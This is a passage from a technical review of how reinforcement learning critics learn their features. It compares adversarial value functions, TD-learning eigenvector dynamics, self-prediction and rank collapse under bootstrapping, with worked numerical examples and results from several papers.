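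Proto-value functions take no account of the actual reward. In the stay-or-switch environment, the random policy's successor representation has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and the leading proto-value function is constant. The table compares it with the other choices of a single feature:

| Feature | Direction | Worst squared error | Average over the four corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of staying in state 1 and switching in state 2 | (0.89, 0.45) | 20.00 | 9.05 |
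| Leading proto-value function | (0.71, 0.71) | 8.00 | 3.25 |
| Principal component of the corners | (0.41, 0.91) | 1.98 | 0.62 |
| Optimal values | (0.45, 0.89) | 1.80 | 0.65 |
| Worst-case optimum | (0.50, 0.87) | 1.54 | 0.80 |

This slightly understates how useful proto-value functions are, because most critics have a bias term that already provides a constant. But the same weakness appears in larger environments. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of features in a four-room maze. The singular vectors of the successor representation approximated value functions less accurately than features computed from both rewards and transitions.

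However, they did generalise well. Approximation error measures the best possible fit, but an agent has to estimate the readout weights from a limited number of noisy returns. Le Lan and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed depends on what they call the effective dimension, which differs from effective rank. Each state has a function that is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The effective dimension is n times the largest squared length that any of these functions has after being projected onto the span of the features. It is low when the span represents all states about equally well, and high when the features can single out one state. In the stay-or-switch example, the constant feature has the lowest possible value of 1, while the worst-case optimum has 1.51. The features that fit all policies best are therefore not always the easiest to learn from, and the representation learning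 problem does not account for the number of samples needed.

### The four-room experiment

Bellemare and colleagues also trained networks in a four-room maze, a grid of 104 squares with narrow gaps in the walls between the rooms. The agent could move in four directions, and its only reward was 1 for reaching the top right square, which ended the episode. The network's input was a list of 104 numbers, with a 1 for the agent's current square and 0 for all the others. A hidden layer of 512 units fed into 16 features, and the network's predictions were linear functions of those features. Because every square had its own input, the network was nearly as flexible as the theory assumes.

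They trained this network on three sets of targets:

- 1,000 adversarial value functions. For each one, they drew random weights between −1 and 1 and improved a policy by 1,000 steps of gradient ascent on δ·V.
- The value functions of 1,000 random policies, each with one randomly chosen action per square.
- One value function, that of an agent moving uniformly at random.

With the single target, the features looked like the value function or its negative. They showed roughly how far each square was from the goal and little else. Training on the value function of the optimal policy gave similar results. The 1,000 random policies produced even worse features, which is surprising for such a large set of targets. This happened because an agent that takes the same randomly chosen action each time it visits a square soon gets stuck at a wall or in a loop. It almost never reaches the goal, so nearly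 all of these value functions are close to zero in most of the maze.

The adversarial value functions produced much richer features. Some were active in one room or part of a room, and others along paths between distant squares. Bellemare and colleagues also computed principal components directly from the value functions, without a network, and again found this long-range structure for adversarial value functions but not for random policies. The components changed relatively little as the number of adversarial value functions varied between 20 and 1,000.

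They then tested whether an agent could learn to reach the goal with these features. They froze the features and trained only the readout with a version of SARSA, a TD method for state–action values, using the known transition probabilities instead of sampled moves. Over 20 random seeds, the agent did not learn a good policy with the features from the single value function, however many it had. The feature matrix had enough rank, but the extra features were in directions that did not help to approximate the values. The adversarial features led to much better policies, about as good as those learned from proto-value functions.

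This is good evidence that targets affect features, since only the targets changed while the network, optimiser and maze stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that the targets must come from the corners of the polytope, because proto-value functions worked about equally well, even though they come from a single policy and leave out the reward. They do reflect where the goal is, because reaching it ends the episode, which changes the transitions. The comparison of the networks' features also relies on pictures of their activations, not on a measured distance between subspaces.

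The single-target result raises a further problem for this view. In theory, one target leaves the other 15 features free to represent anything, but they became near copies of the value function. The choice of target can't explain this by itself, so something about the network or its training must also have contributed.

### Limits of the method

Finding the adversarial value function for a given δ is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of states. Bellemare and colleagues prove the NP-hardness using the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of sets that together contain every item on a list.

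Suppose the items are 1 to 4 and the sets are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4} and {4}. In the corresponding environment, each item is a state with weight 1 and each set is a state with weight −1/4. From an item, the agent can move to any set that contains it. From a set, it can move either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step or to a state that gives no reward. Every item should lead to the reward, but each set that leads there lowers the weighted sum. The best policy therefore sends all the items through as few sets as possible, in this case two. With γ = 0.5, each item has value 1/2 and each set that leads to the reward has value 1, so the weighted sum is 4 × 1/2 − 2 × 1/4 = 1.5.

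The problem is hard even though actions in this environment have deterministic outcomes. The values would be easy to compute if we knew in which states to maximise and in which to minimise, but it is hard to find the pattern of signs that corresponds to δ. Worst-case hardness does not rule out good approximations, and in the four-room maze gradient ascent usually found reasonable ones, although it sometimes got stuck.

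Bellemare and colleagues also computed their targets in a table, with exact knowledge of the transition probabilities, and they say the algorithm has limited practical relevance in this form. In a large environment, an agent would have to learn the adversarial value functions alongside its main task, from experience gathered under a different policy, which is often unstable. With millions of similar states, the random weights would also need to vary smoothly instead of jumping from one state to the next. Drawing the weights at random is inefficient too, because many draws lead to similar value functions.

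The theory also assumes that the features are unconstrained. A real network uses the same weights for all its inputs, so changing the features of one state usually changes those of similar states. The network may be unable to represent the principal components, and even if it can, training may not find them. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) analyses training in the limit of very many outputs, which predict the values of several policies. All the outputs act on the same feature directions, so training pushes those directions toward the mean of the targets. The paper suggests initialising the network so that the features for different tasks start out independent.

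### Which value functions to predict

Dabney and colleagues agree that a critic should fit more than its current value function, but they argue that covering the whole polytope is too strict a requirement, because an agent passes through only a small part of it while improving its policy. In the stay-or-switch example, policy iteration from (0, 0) goes to (2, 6) and then to (3, 6). It never visits (2, 1), the corner that made the worst-case problem difficult. If a single feature has to fit only the three value functions on this path, the best direction is (5, 12), and the worst squared error falls from 1.54 to 0.21.

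Future value functions are unknown during training, so Dabney and colleagues used past ones as auxiliary tasks. They tested this on 57 Atari games with Double DQN. They saved each network at intervals and measured how well its features could fit the value functions from earlier and later in the same run. Past value functions, or mixtures of them, worked best. They did better than the values of policies trained on random artificial rewards, the experiment's closest approximation to covering the polytope. Agents whose features fitted later value functions well also tended to have higher final scores, and the best agents scored about twice as high as ordinary Double DQN. These results support the idea that targets shape features, but they suggest that adversarial value functions are not the most useful targets for an agent with one task.

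A smaller study also suggests that using only one policy is a weakness. Rafiee, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict future observations under various policies, then froze the features and used them to learn a main task. In four small environments, with 30 runs each, predictions about the main task's policy tended to help less than predictions about policies that maximised the observed signals. Even predictions about a random policy usually worked better than no pre-training.

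Proto-value functions have been easier to scale up than adversarial value functions. *Proto-Value Networks* (Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) extended proto-value functions to Atari games by predicting a random policy's visits to sets of states. The paper describes earlier work on worst-case objectives, including that of Bellemare and colleagues, as primarily theoretical.

However, a random policy may be a poor source of features for an agent with many possible tasks. Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024), in *Proto Successor Measure*, argue that a random policy's eigenvectors usually can't represent the value functions of all policies. They propose learning a basis for the discounted visits instead. These visits satisfy linear equations, so a fixed set of basis tables plus an offset can express the visit table of any policy. Multiplying a visit table by any reward then gives the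 policy's values for that reward.

Agarwal and colleagues compared this method with features from a random walk, using 128 features for each and testing the agents on new tasks without further practice. On a simulated walking robot, their method averaged 689 and the random-walk features averaged 137. On a simulated cheetah, the scores were 626 and 317. The scores were closer in the other two environments, at 619 and 601 for a four-legged robot and 514 and 501 for a moving point. The random-walk agent used its features to describe rewards and trained separate policies for them, so the comparison did not directly test how well the features express values. But the results suggest that the link between proto-value functions and adversarial value functions in the four-room maze, where the goal never moved, may not extend to agents with many different goals.

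## Second view: temporal-difference training encodes the environment's transitions

Lyle and Rowland give the main argument that a critic's features depend on whether it learns by Monte Carlo regression or TD learning, not only on the values it ends up predicting. They prove that bootstrapped estimates pick up structure from the transition matrix as they converge to the correct values, even if the agent never receives a reward. Under further assumptions, a network's features pick up the same structure.

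### How errors fade

The argument starts with a plain table of values. Suppose that training moves every state's estimate toward its TD target at the same rate, in steps so small that training time t is effectively continuous. The estimates V_t then follow

dV_t/dt = r + γPV_t − V_t

The true value function V satisfies r = V − γPV. Substituting this for r gives an equation for the error alone:

d(V_t − V)/dt = −(I − γP)(V_t − V)

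Its solution is

V_t − V = exp(−t(I − γP)) (V₀ − V)

The exponential of a matrix only rescales that matrix's eigenvectors, so the part of the error along an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−t(1 − γλ)). The parts with the largest eigenvalues therefore shrink most slowly.

This happens because TD targets contain errors too. Suppose γ is 0.5 and every estimate is too high by 1. Every target is then too high by 0.5, so training removes the error half as fast as it would with correct targets. But if the errors at the possible next states average to zero, the targets are correct on average and training removes the error at full speed.

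Take a chain with two states. From state 1, the agent stays with probability 0.9 and moves to state 2 with probability 0.1. From state 2, it does either with probability 0.5. The transition matrix is

P = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.5, 0.5]]

Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −5), with eigenvalue 0.4. With γ = 0.5, the decay rates are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the initial error is (2, −4), which is the sum of the two eigenvectors, it develops as follows:

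| Training time t | Error under TD learning | Error under Monte Carlo regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −4) | (2, −4) |
| 1 | (1.06, −1.64) | (0.74, −1.47) |
| 5 | (0.100, −0.009) | (0.013, −0.027) |
| 10 | (0.0071, 0.0051) | (0.00009, −0.00018) |

By t = 10, the ratio of the slow part to the fast part has grown by a factor of exp(0.3 × 10), or about 20. The TD error began with opposite signs in the two states and is now approaching the same value in both. If the environment has no rewards, the true values are 0 and the table shows the estimates themselves. Even then, the shape of the estimates depends on P.

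Under Monte Carlo regression, the targets are the true values on average, so the error follows exp(−t)(V₀ − V). Every part fades at the same rate, and the error in state 2 is always −2 times the error in state 1. The estimates move in a straight line from where they started to the true values, and nothing about P shows up along the way. (Monte Carlo regression also looks faster here, but the equations leave out the noise in observed returns.)

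The size of the effect depends on how much the targets rely on bootstrapping. With γ = 0.99, the two decay rates are 0.01 and 0.604, so by t = 10 the slow part has grown by a factor of about 380 relative to the fast part. Lyle and Rowland show that if the target includes n observed rewards before it bootstraps, the eigenvectors stay the same and the decay rate becomes 1 − (γλ)ⁿ. With n = 5 and γ = 0.5, the rates are 0.97 and almost exactly 1, so the factor is only 1.4. Critics that use long stretches of observed reward should therefore show much less of this structure.

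### One value function or several

For a single value function, the last error to disappear is an equal offset in every state, because the top eigenvector is the constant function. This offset has the same form in a maze as in a card game, so it reveals little about the environment. Only the order in which the other parts of the error disappear reflects the particular environment.

Several value functions together reveal more eigenvectors than one does. Suppose d separate tables learn the same values from different random starting points. Each table's error approaches a constant, but the tables differ in how much of each eigenvector they contain. Subtracting the right multiple of one error from another cancels the constant part, leaving a vector that lies mostly along the second eigenvector. Lyle and Rowland prove that, for almost every set of starting points, the span of the d errors approaches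 the span of the top d eigenvectors, which they call eigen-basis functions. The proof assumes that P has a full set of real eigenvectors with distinct eigenvalues.

"Top" here means the largest eigenvalues, taking sign into account. The sign matters because a part with eigenvalue −0.9 decays at rate 1 + 0.9γ, faster than any part with a positive eigenvalue. The 2021 paper ranks eigenvalues by absolute value. Lyle's thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, corrects the ranking and calls the leading, slowly changing eigenvectors smooth.

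### From values to features

In a network, the features and the readout weights change together. Write δ for the vector of TD errors, r + γPΦw − Φw. If the features of each state can change freely, gradient descent gives

dΦ/dt = δwᵀ

dw/dt = Φᵀδ

where both learning rates are 1. Each feature changes by a multiple of the same vector δ, and the multiplier is that feature's readout weight.

This is a problem when rewards are sparse. An agent that has not yet found a reward should predict 0 everywhere, and its critic can do so by shrinking w to 0. Once w is close to 0, the features stop changing, whatever they are. Lyle and Rowland solved these equations numerically for a random walk in a four-room maze with no reward. With a single output, the features stayed largely fixed.

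The first equation may also explain why 16 features became near copies of the value function when Bellemare and colleagues trained a network on a single target. With one regression target and small initial features, δ is roughly the value function, and training adds multiples of it to every feature.

With many outputs, or heads, the features have to keep changing. Suppose that h heads all predict the same value function from shared features. Each head has its own readout weights, drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/h, and training never changes them. Adding up the heads' contributions gives

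dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ(Σ wₘwₘᵀ) + r(Σ wₘᵀ)

The sum of the matrices wₘwₘᵀ approaches the identity matrix as h grows. Its diagonal entries are sums of h squares that average 1/h each, while the products off the diagonal are as often negative as positive and cancel out. In the limit,

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ + rεᵀ

where ε is a random vector that stays fixed during training. If there is no reward, the last term vanishes and every feature obeys the same equation as the value error did. The span of the d features therefore approaches the span of the top d eigenvectors of P.

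The same calculation for Monte Carlo regression replaces I − γP with I. With no reward, all features then shrink at the same rate, so their span never changes. This comparison is the strongest case for the second view because the heads, initial features and true values are the same in both calculations, and only bootstrapping turns the features toward the eigenvectors of P.

Such a span is useful because it is an invariant subspace, meaning that P maps it into itself. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) points out that if the reward is linear in features with this property, the value function is too. Each term in the sum V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + … then lies in the span. In the two-state chain, the reward (2, −4) is (1, 1) + (1, −5), and its value function is 2 × (1, 1) + 1.25 × (1, −5) = (3.25, −4.25). The factors 2 and 1.25 are 1/(1 − γλ) for the two eigenvalues. An agent that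 already has these features only needs to fit the immediate reward. However, a reward in one square of a large maze usually has components along many eigenvectors, so a few smooth features will fit it badly.

### What the theorem leaves out

When there is a reward, the features don't end up at the eigenvectors. Setting dΦ/dt to 0 in the limiting equation gives Φ = Vεᵀ, so every feature becomes a multiple of the value function. Only the remaining distance to that endpoint lines up with the eigenvectors, and that distance shrinks to nothing. In a real agent the policy keeps changing and the critic may never get there, but for a fixed policy the effect is temporary. (In a second version of the theorem, where the weights have variance 1 and the learning rate is 1/h, the reward term averages out and the features behave as if there were no reward at all.)

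Without a reward, the features shrink unevenly toward 0 while their span improves. Suppose the two-state chain has two features, each equal to 1 in one state and 0 in the other. They can express any value function at every time t. But by t = 20, one singular value makes up more than 99% of the total, so the effective rank has fallen from 2 to 1. A readout would need very large weights to use the second direction.

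Fixed readout weights are the most restrictive assumption, since ordinary critics train theirs. According to the thesis, analogous results hold if the weights learn slowly enough, but at normal rates the outcome can be quite different. Lyle and Rowland simulated 10 features and 20 heads in the four-room maze, again without reward. At first, the features resembled smooth eigenvectors. Later they converged to the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, which is the least smooth and should vanish first under the theorem. With fixed weights and enough heads, the features went to smooth eigenvectors as predicted. Lyle and Rowland do not explain the reversal. Le Lan and colleagues study the opposite extreme, where the weights fully converge before each change in the features, and find that invariant subspaces other than the top one are unstable.

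The equations also assume that training visits all states equally often, and they share the first view's assumption that the features are unconstrained.

### Random cumulants

One way to stop the features from shrinking to 0 is to give the heads something to predict. Lyle and Rowland assign each head its own random cumulant, an artificial reward with a randomly drawn value in every state. With many heads and fixed weights, the limiting equation becomes

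dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ + Z

where Z is a random matrix with one column per feature. If the cumulants are independent across states with equal variance, so are the entries in each column of Z. The features settle at MZ, where M is the successor representation (I − γP)⁻¹. Each feature is then the value function of a random reward.

Multiplying by M stretches the random columns of Z more in some directions than in others. The directions of greatest stretch are the top left singular vectors of M, which Lyle and Rowland call resolvent singular basis functions. (The resolvent is another name for M.) In the two-state chain,

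M = [[1.875, 0.125], [0.625, 1.375]]

and its leading left singular vector is about (0.84, 0.54). This gives more weight to state 1, where the agent spends five sixths of its time, whereas the leading eigenvector weights both states equally. On average, about three quarters of a feature's squared length lies along the leading singular vector. The features are therefore only biased toward these directions, and d of them don't exactly span the top d singular vectors.

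The first view gives these same vectors for random rewards, where they are the principal components of the targets. In both views the same directions matter most in the end, but the features change differently during training, because the remaining distance to MZ still shrinks along the eigenvectors of P.

The choice of targets can also matter less than the first view suggests, because a very large number of heads with fixed weights act like their average. If each head predicts the values of a randomly chosen deterministic policy, the unsettled part of the features approaches the top eigenvectors of the uniformly random policy. Heads with different discounts act as if they all had the average discount.

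Lyle and Rowland also compared how useful the two sets of vectors are. They ran policy iteration on a chain of 30 states, with a reward of 2 for pushing against the left end and 1 for pushing against the right end. For each policy, they computed four features and measured the angle between their span and the value functions of the other policies. The singular vectors generally came closer than either the eigenvectors or random features. When they added the current policy's value function as a fifth feature, however, the eigenvectors were better at representing the next policy's values. This second setup is closer to TD learning, whose late estimates are the value function plus a mixture of top eigenvectors. But they tested only one small environment and computed the features directly instead of training a network to find them.

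### Features that predict themselves

Bootstrapping can have a similar effect without any values or rewards. In self-predictive learning, a network predicts its own features at the next step from its features now. The loss for one transition is

‖φ(s)F − SG(φ(s′))‖²

where F is a d × d matrix, the predictor, and SG is the same stop-gradient as in TD learning. Identical features for every state would make this loss 0, so it is surprising that the method works at all.

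Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* that the stop-gradient prevents this collapse if F is always the best predictor for the current features. As in any least-squares fit, the best F's prediction errors are uncorrelated with the features. The features change only along combinations of these errors, so ΦᵀΦ, the table of inner products between features, stays constant. The features can rotate, but their lengths and the angles between them can't change. In simulations on 100 random environments, two features that started out perpendicular stayed nearly perpendicular when both conditions held. They grew more alike when Tang and colleagues removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor.

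The rotation has a preferred direction if P is symmetric, training samples all states equally, and the features start perpendicular to each other with length 1. In that case, the sum of the squared entries of ΦᵀPΦ never falls during training. When the features are eigenvectors of P, this sum equals the sum of their squared eigenvalues, so it is largest for the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues.

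Unlike TD learning, self-prediction uses the absolute values of the eigenvalues. Suppose an agent switches between two states with probability 0.9 at each step. The eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue −0.8. Under TD learning with γ = 0.5, the alternating pattern (1, −1) has a decay rate of 1.4 and soon disappears. It is a good feature for self-prediction because its next value is easy to predict from its current one. The self-prediction objective is 1 at the constant feature, 0.64 at the alternating feature and 0 at a point in between. The objective never falls during training, so a feature that starts near the alternating pattern cannot pass through that point to reach the constant one. Tang and colleagues use this environment to show that self-prediction need not find the top eigenvectors.

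If P is not symmetric, the objective can fall during training. It still rose substantially in most of their random environments, but it barely changed in a three-state example they constructed. To handle such cases, they propose training two sets of features, one that predicts forward in time and one that predicts backward. These move toward the left and right singular vectors of P.

Perfectly predictable features can still be useless, because they can follow the environment's transitions closely and leave out everything the agent controls. *H-JEPA* (2026), which trains a world model for planning from images, reports runs in which the features described little except the background of the scene. Replacing the agent's actions with those from another episode changed the model's predictions by less than 5% in all fifteen runs of one experiment. The runs used a stop-gradient but lacked a near-optimal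 predictor, so the guarantee against collapse did not apply. A better predictor might not have helped, because if the background stays the same throughout an episode, any function of it has eigenvalue 1 within that episode, which puts it among the top eigenvectors.

### The constant eigenvector

The constant function is the most predictable feature, and both TD learning and self-prediction tend to preserve it. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *R2R2* that this conflicts with a common technique for keeping features distinct, which subtracts each feature's mean and then penalises correlations between features. Subtracting the mean removes the constant part. Their method, R2R2, penalises the raw inner products between features, without subtracting the means.

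The tests used simulated robots, with 20 training updates for every step in the environment. Adding R2R2 to TD7, an algorithm that already uses self-prediction, raised the average normalised score over 11 tasks from 1.02 to 1.24. A version that subtracted the means did worse on a task where a four-legged robot must trot. On a humanoid running task, the effective rank stayed high with R2R2 but fell steadily with the version that subtracted the means, much as it did with no penalty.

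These results support changing the penalty, but they are weaker evidence that the constant direction carries valuable information. That direction cannot distinguish one state from another, and a bias term can supply it. Song and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that relying on the bias makes training harder. They compared the two versions of the penalty on only one or two tasks.

The constant direction also affects how to interpret a critic's effective rank. Some researchers subtract each feature's mean before computing it, and others do not. If TD learning has left a large constant part in the features, that part will dominate the raw singular values and make the effective rank look low. Subtracting the means removes that part, so the same critic can have a much higher effective rank.

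## Third view: bootstrapping reduces the rank of the features

When the two-state chain had no reward, its two features could still express every value function after TD learning, but their effective rank had fallen from 2 to 1. Kumar and colleagues found similar falls in large networks and argue that bootstrapping causes them. In what they call implicit under-parameterization, training a value network lowers the effective rank of its features as a by-product, so a large network behaves like a small one. On this view, a critic's features use fewer directions the longer it trains on its own estimates.

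The experiments use fitted Q-iteration. In each round, the program computes targets from the current network, holds them fixed and takes a number of gradient steps to fit them. The next round computes new targets from the updated network. DQN works roughly this way, with a new round whenever it updates the target network.

### How far the rank fell

Rank fell most consistently in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded transitions. Kumar and colleagues trained DQN on recordings of an earlier DQN agent playing five Atari games, with 2.5 million steps per game. They measured effective rank on samples of 2,048 transitions. After an initial period, the rank dropped steeply, often to between 20 and 100 out of a possible 512. Scores generally dropped as well.

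The rank also fell in a 16 × 16 maze and in simulated robots from the Gym benchmark, trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous movements. In the maze, the rank fell more with 200 gradient steps per round than with 10.

Rank and scores fell in a similar way with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which is designed to counteract a well-known weakness of offline agents. These agents can come to prefer actions that are rare or missing in the recordings, for which their estimates may be badly wrong. CQL lowers estimates that look too high and raises those of recorded actions, so this weakness probably doesn't explain the falls.

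Online agents collect new data as they learn. DQN normally takes one gradient step for every four steps in the game. Taking more gradient steps gets more use out of the data, but it made the rank fall earlier and further, and the scores were worse. A network that takes eight times as many gradient steps has trained for longer at any given point in the game, so the networks were also compared after the same number of gradient steps. Those that reused their data more still had lower rank in four of the five games. The rank also fell in Rainbow, an improved version of DQN whose targets include several observed rewards before bootstrapping.

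The online robot experiments were an exception. More gradient steps raised the effective rank in three of the four environments, and the agents performed well. In Ant, a more complex environment with a four-legged robot, rank and performance both fell.

Because effective rank also depends on the scale of the features, Kumar and colleagues tested directly what the features could express. In the maze, they calculated the optimal values exactly and fitted a new linear readout of the critic's features to them. The error rose as the rank fell, and by the end of training the features could not express the optimal values at all. The rise in error is better evidence of lost capacity than the fall in rank. In a version of the maze where each square had its own input, the rank fell by only about five and the error went down.

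### Ruling out other causes

Too little data, a changing policy or some lasting damage to the weights could also lower the rank. Kumar and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time:

| Change | Tested in | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as much data | Atari | Still fell |
| A new random network in every round | Maze | Still fell |
| One fixed policy to evaluate | Atari | Still fell |
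| Observed returns as targets | Atari | Rose, then levelled off |
| Exact values of the current policy as targets | Maze | No significant fall |

The result with new networks shows that whatever lowers the rank from round to round can act through the targets, because the targets are all that a new network gets from the old one.

The comparison with observed returns is the main argument that bootstrapping reduces the rank, but it is not conclusive on its own. Observed returns are noisy, and a network may need extra directions to fit the noise. They also stay the same throughout training, whereas bootstrapped targets keep changing. The last experiment in the table addresses both problems by using exact values as targets, which contain no noise and changed as the policy improved. The rank still did not fall significantly, and it could rise with longer training. However, this experiment used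 only a small maze.

### Repeated fitting in a kernel model

Kumar and colleagues also propose two mathematical models of the effect, both for a fixed policy. The first replaces the network with kernel regression, a method that fits smooth patterns more closely than irregular ones. A network behaves somewhat like this if each round stops before the network has fully fitted its targets. Fitting a vector of targets y gives the estimates Ay, where the matrix A keeps most of a smooth pattern and shrinks an irregular one.

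Suppose all estimates start at 0. The first round fits the rewards r, and the second fits r + γPAr. Writing S for γPA, which combines the discount, the transitions and the smoothing, the estimates after k rounds are

Q_k = A(I + S + S² + … + Sᵏ⁻¹)r

Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, the sum in brackets multiplies the rewards by 1 + λ + … + λᵏ⁻¹, which equals (1 − λᵏ)/(1 − λ). The table shows this factor for two eigenvalues:

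| Rounds | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.1 | Smaller ÷ larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 1.11 | 0.17 |
| Limit | 10 | 1.11 | 0.11 |

The first factor keeps growing for many rounds, while the second is almost finished after two. Kumar and colleagues prove that if the eigenvectors of S are perpendicular and its eigenvalues are real and nonnegative, every such ratio falls in every round, so the effective rank of the sum cannot rise. With other eigenvalues, the ratio can rise for a while. For example, with eigenvalues of 0.9 and −0.5, it is 0.26 after two rounds, 0.28 after three and 0.18 after four. For this more general case, they prove that the ratio falls along an infinite subsequence of rounds, with a generally downward trend in between.

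This is weaker support than it may seem, because the ratio levels off at 0.11 instead of approaching 0. Even in the limit, the larger factor makes up only 90% of the total, so the effective rank of this example stays at 2 under the 99% threshold.

The theorem is also about the sum in brackets, which maps rewards to values, whereas the experiments measured the feature matrix. Kernel regression keeps the kernel fixed, so it has no learned features whose rank could fall.

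The model also doesn't clearly separate the two training methods. Without smoothing, the sum approaches the successor representation (I − γP)⁻¹, which is uneven regardless of how the critic learns its values. With Monte Carlo targets, the smoothed critic would output A(I − γP)⁻¹r after one round, and this map is also uneven. The model shows how unevenness builds up over rounds of bootstrapping, but it gives no obvious reason why Monte Carlo training would leave the features with a higher rank.

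### A deep linear network

The second model, a deep linear network, does learn its features. It is a stack of at least three weight matrices with no nonlinearities between them. The last matrix is the readout, and the product W of the others turns the input into features. If the inputs vary in every direction, the features have the same rank as W.

Kumar and colleagues assume that the gradient steps are very small and that neighbouring feature layers start with the same singular values. If there are L feature layers, each singular value σ of W then changes at a speed proportional to

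σ^(2 − 2/L) × the push from the loss in that direction

For three feature layers, the exponent is 4/3. If the loss pushes equally hard in two directions, a singular value of 8 grows 16 times as fast as a singular value of 1, so the ratio between them keeps increasing. The gradient for one layer is multiplied by the weights of the others, so a direction that is already strong in every layer grows faster. With two feature layers, the exponent is 1, and the ratio changes only if the loss pushes harder in one direction. In the Atari game Seaquest, the largest singular values of a real network did grow orders of magnitude larger than the small ones.

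None of this requires bootstrapping. Effective rank also falls in supervised learning, and *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports sharp falls in networks that classify images. Kumar and colleagues argue that bootstrapping makes the falls compound. Suppose the critic is close to its final values, so that its new targets are nearly the same as its current outputs. It could fit them almost perfectly by keeping its weights. Kumar and colleagues assume that gradient descent instead ends each round at the weights that minimise

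squared error + λ × effective rank

for some positive number λ. It is then worth accepting a small error in exchange for a lower rank. The next targets come from this lower-rank network, and the same thing can happen again.

Far from the final values, the rewards and transitions can add rank back in each round, so it is unclear whether the rank rises or falls overall. Kumar and colleagues prove that this addition is zero near the final values, so the rank falls there whenever some error remains. They also trained a deep linear network near the final values, and drops in its effective rank coincided with moves away from the correct values.

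The argument depends heavily on the assumed rank penalty. Kumar and colleagues say that the true form of the bias is unknown and that they chose this one to simplify the analysis. The choice matters most in the case where they expect the rank to fall, when a network's outputs already equal its targets. The error and its gradient are then zero, so plain gradient descent would not change the weights, and only the penalty lowers the rank. Lyle and Rowland's equations can produce low rank without such a penalty, because when there are no rewards, bootstrapping shrinks some directions faster than others. But those equations assume fixed readout weights.

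### Penalising uneven singular values

If low rank harms the agent, raising it should help. Kumar and colleagues added a penalty to the loss, equal to a small constant times

σ_max² − σ_min²

where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values of the features in a batch of data. In the maze, the effective rank then fell gradually and levelled off, much as it does in supervised learning. On Atari the penalty generally raised the rank, and it changed the scores as follows:

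| Agent | Games improved | Median change in score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, offline | 16 of 16 | +74.5% |
| CQL, offline | 11 of 16 | +14.1% |
| Rainbow, online with frequent updates | 12 of 16 | +20.6% |
| DQN, online with frequent updates | – | −11.5% |

The offline DQN result is impressive, although plain DQN is a weak method for small offline datasets and so had the most room to improve. The penalty isn't a general fix, since online DQN performed worse with it, and Kumar and colleagues themselves describe it as treating a symptom.

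It is also hard to tell why the penalty helps. For the singular values 100, 10, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, it equals 100² − 0.5², or 10,000 − 0.25, so it evens out the singular values mainly by shrinking the features along their dominant direction. The agents might therefore have benefited from smaller features rather than more varied ones.

### Feature co-adaptation

Several of the same researchers later proposed an explanation in which the size of the features is central. In *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) looked at pairs of feature vectors instead of the whole matrix. For each transition, they computed the dot product of the features φ(s, a) of the current state and action and the features φ(s′, a′) of the next state and action. In offline agents, these dot products kept growing even when the average value estimate had settled down. The researchers call this feature co-adaptation.

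A dot product can grow because the two vectors point in more similar directions or because they get longer. In the Atari games, consecutive features already pointed in almost the same direction. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the dot products rose even though the directions became less similar, so the vectors must have grown longer.

Large dot products can make TD learning unstable. An example is a single transition with no reward, where the only feature is 1 now and 2 at the next step, and γ is 0.9. With a readout weight of 1, the estimate is 1 and the target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Training raises the weight to close the gap, but at a weight of 2 the estimate is 2 and the target is 3.6. The correct value is 0, and each step moves the estimate further from it. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that, with fixed features, linear TD learning does not converge if the sum of the dot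 products over the data is at least 1/γ times the sum of the squared lengths of the current features.

### Targets that use unseen actions

To find out when co-adaptation occurs, Kumar and colleagues trained critics in four ways on 1% of the recordings from two Atari games. The methods differed in which next action, if any, they used to compute the target:

| Method | Next action in the target | Dot products |
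|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo regression | None | Stayed low |
| Offline SARSA | The one in the recording | Stayed low |
| TD with sampled actions | Drawn from the policy that made the recordings | Kept growing |
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimate | Kept growing |

The important comparison is between the two middle rows. Both methods bootstrap and estimate the value of the same policy. But a sampled action may never occur in the recording from that state, and then the critic uses its estimate for that action as a target without ever training it. In two small mazes with 256 recorded transitions each, the dot products under the two methods rose together at first, then kept rising with sampled actions but levelled off or fell under offline SARSA.

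This result narrows the third view, because offline SARSA should have shown the same growth in dot products if bootstrapping alone were responsible. The 2020 Atari controls could not reveal this difference because their fixed-policy runs also computed targets for actions that the recordings might not contain. But the 2021 comparison measured dot products, not effective rank, so it does not directly show that offline SARSA would keep the rank high.

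Kumar and colleagues explain the growth by the noise in training. A large network can fit the same data exactly with many different settings of its weights. Each gradient step uses a random sample of the data, and the resulting noise makes the weights drift among these settings. Earlier research on supervised learning had shown that under certain kinds of noise the drift favours settings where the output is not very sensitive to the weights. For TD learning there is an extra term. With a simple model of the noise, and counting only the readout weights, the drift tends to lower the sum over all transitions of

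‖φ(s, a)‖² − γ φ(s, a)·φ(s′, a′)

The first term favours short feature vectors, and the second favours large dot products between consecutive ones.

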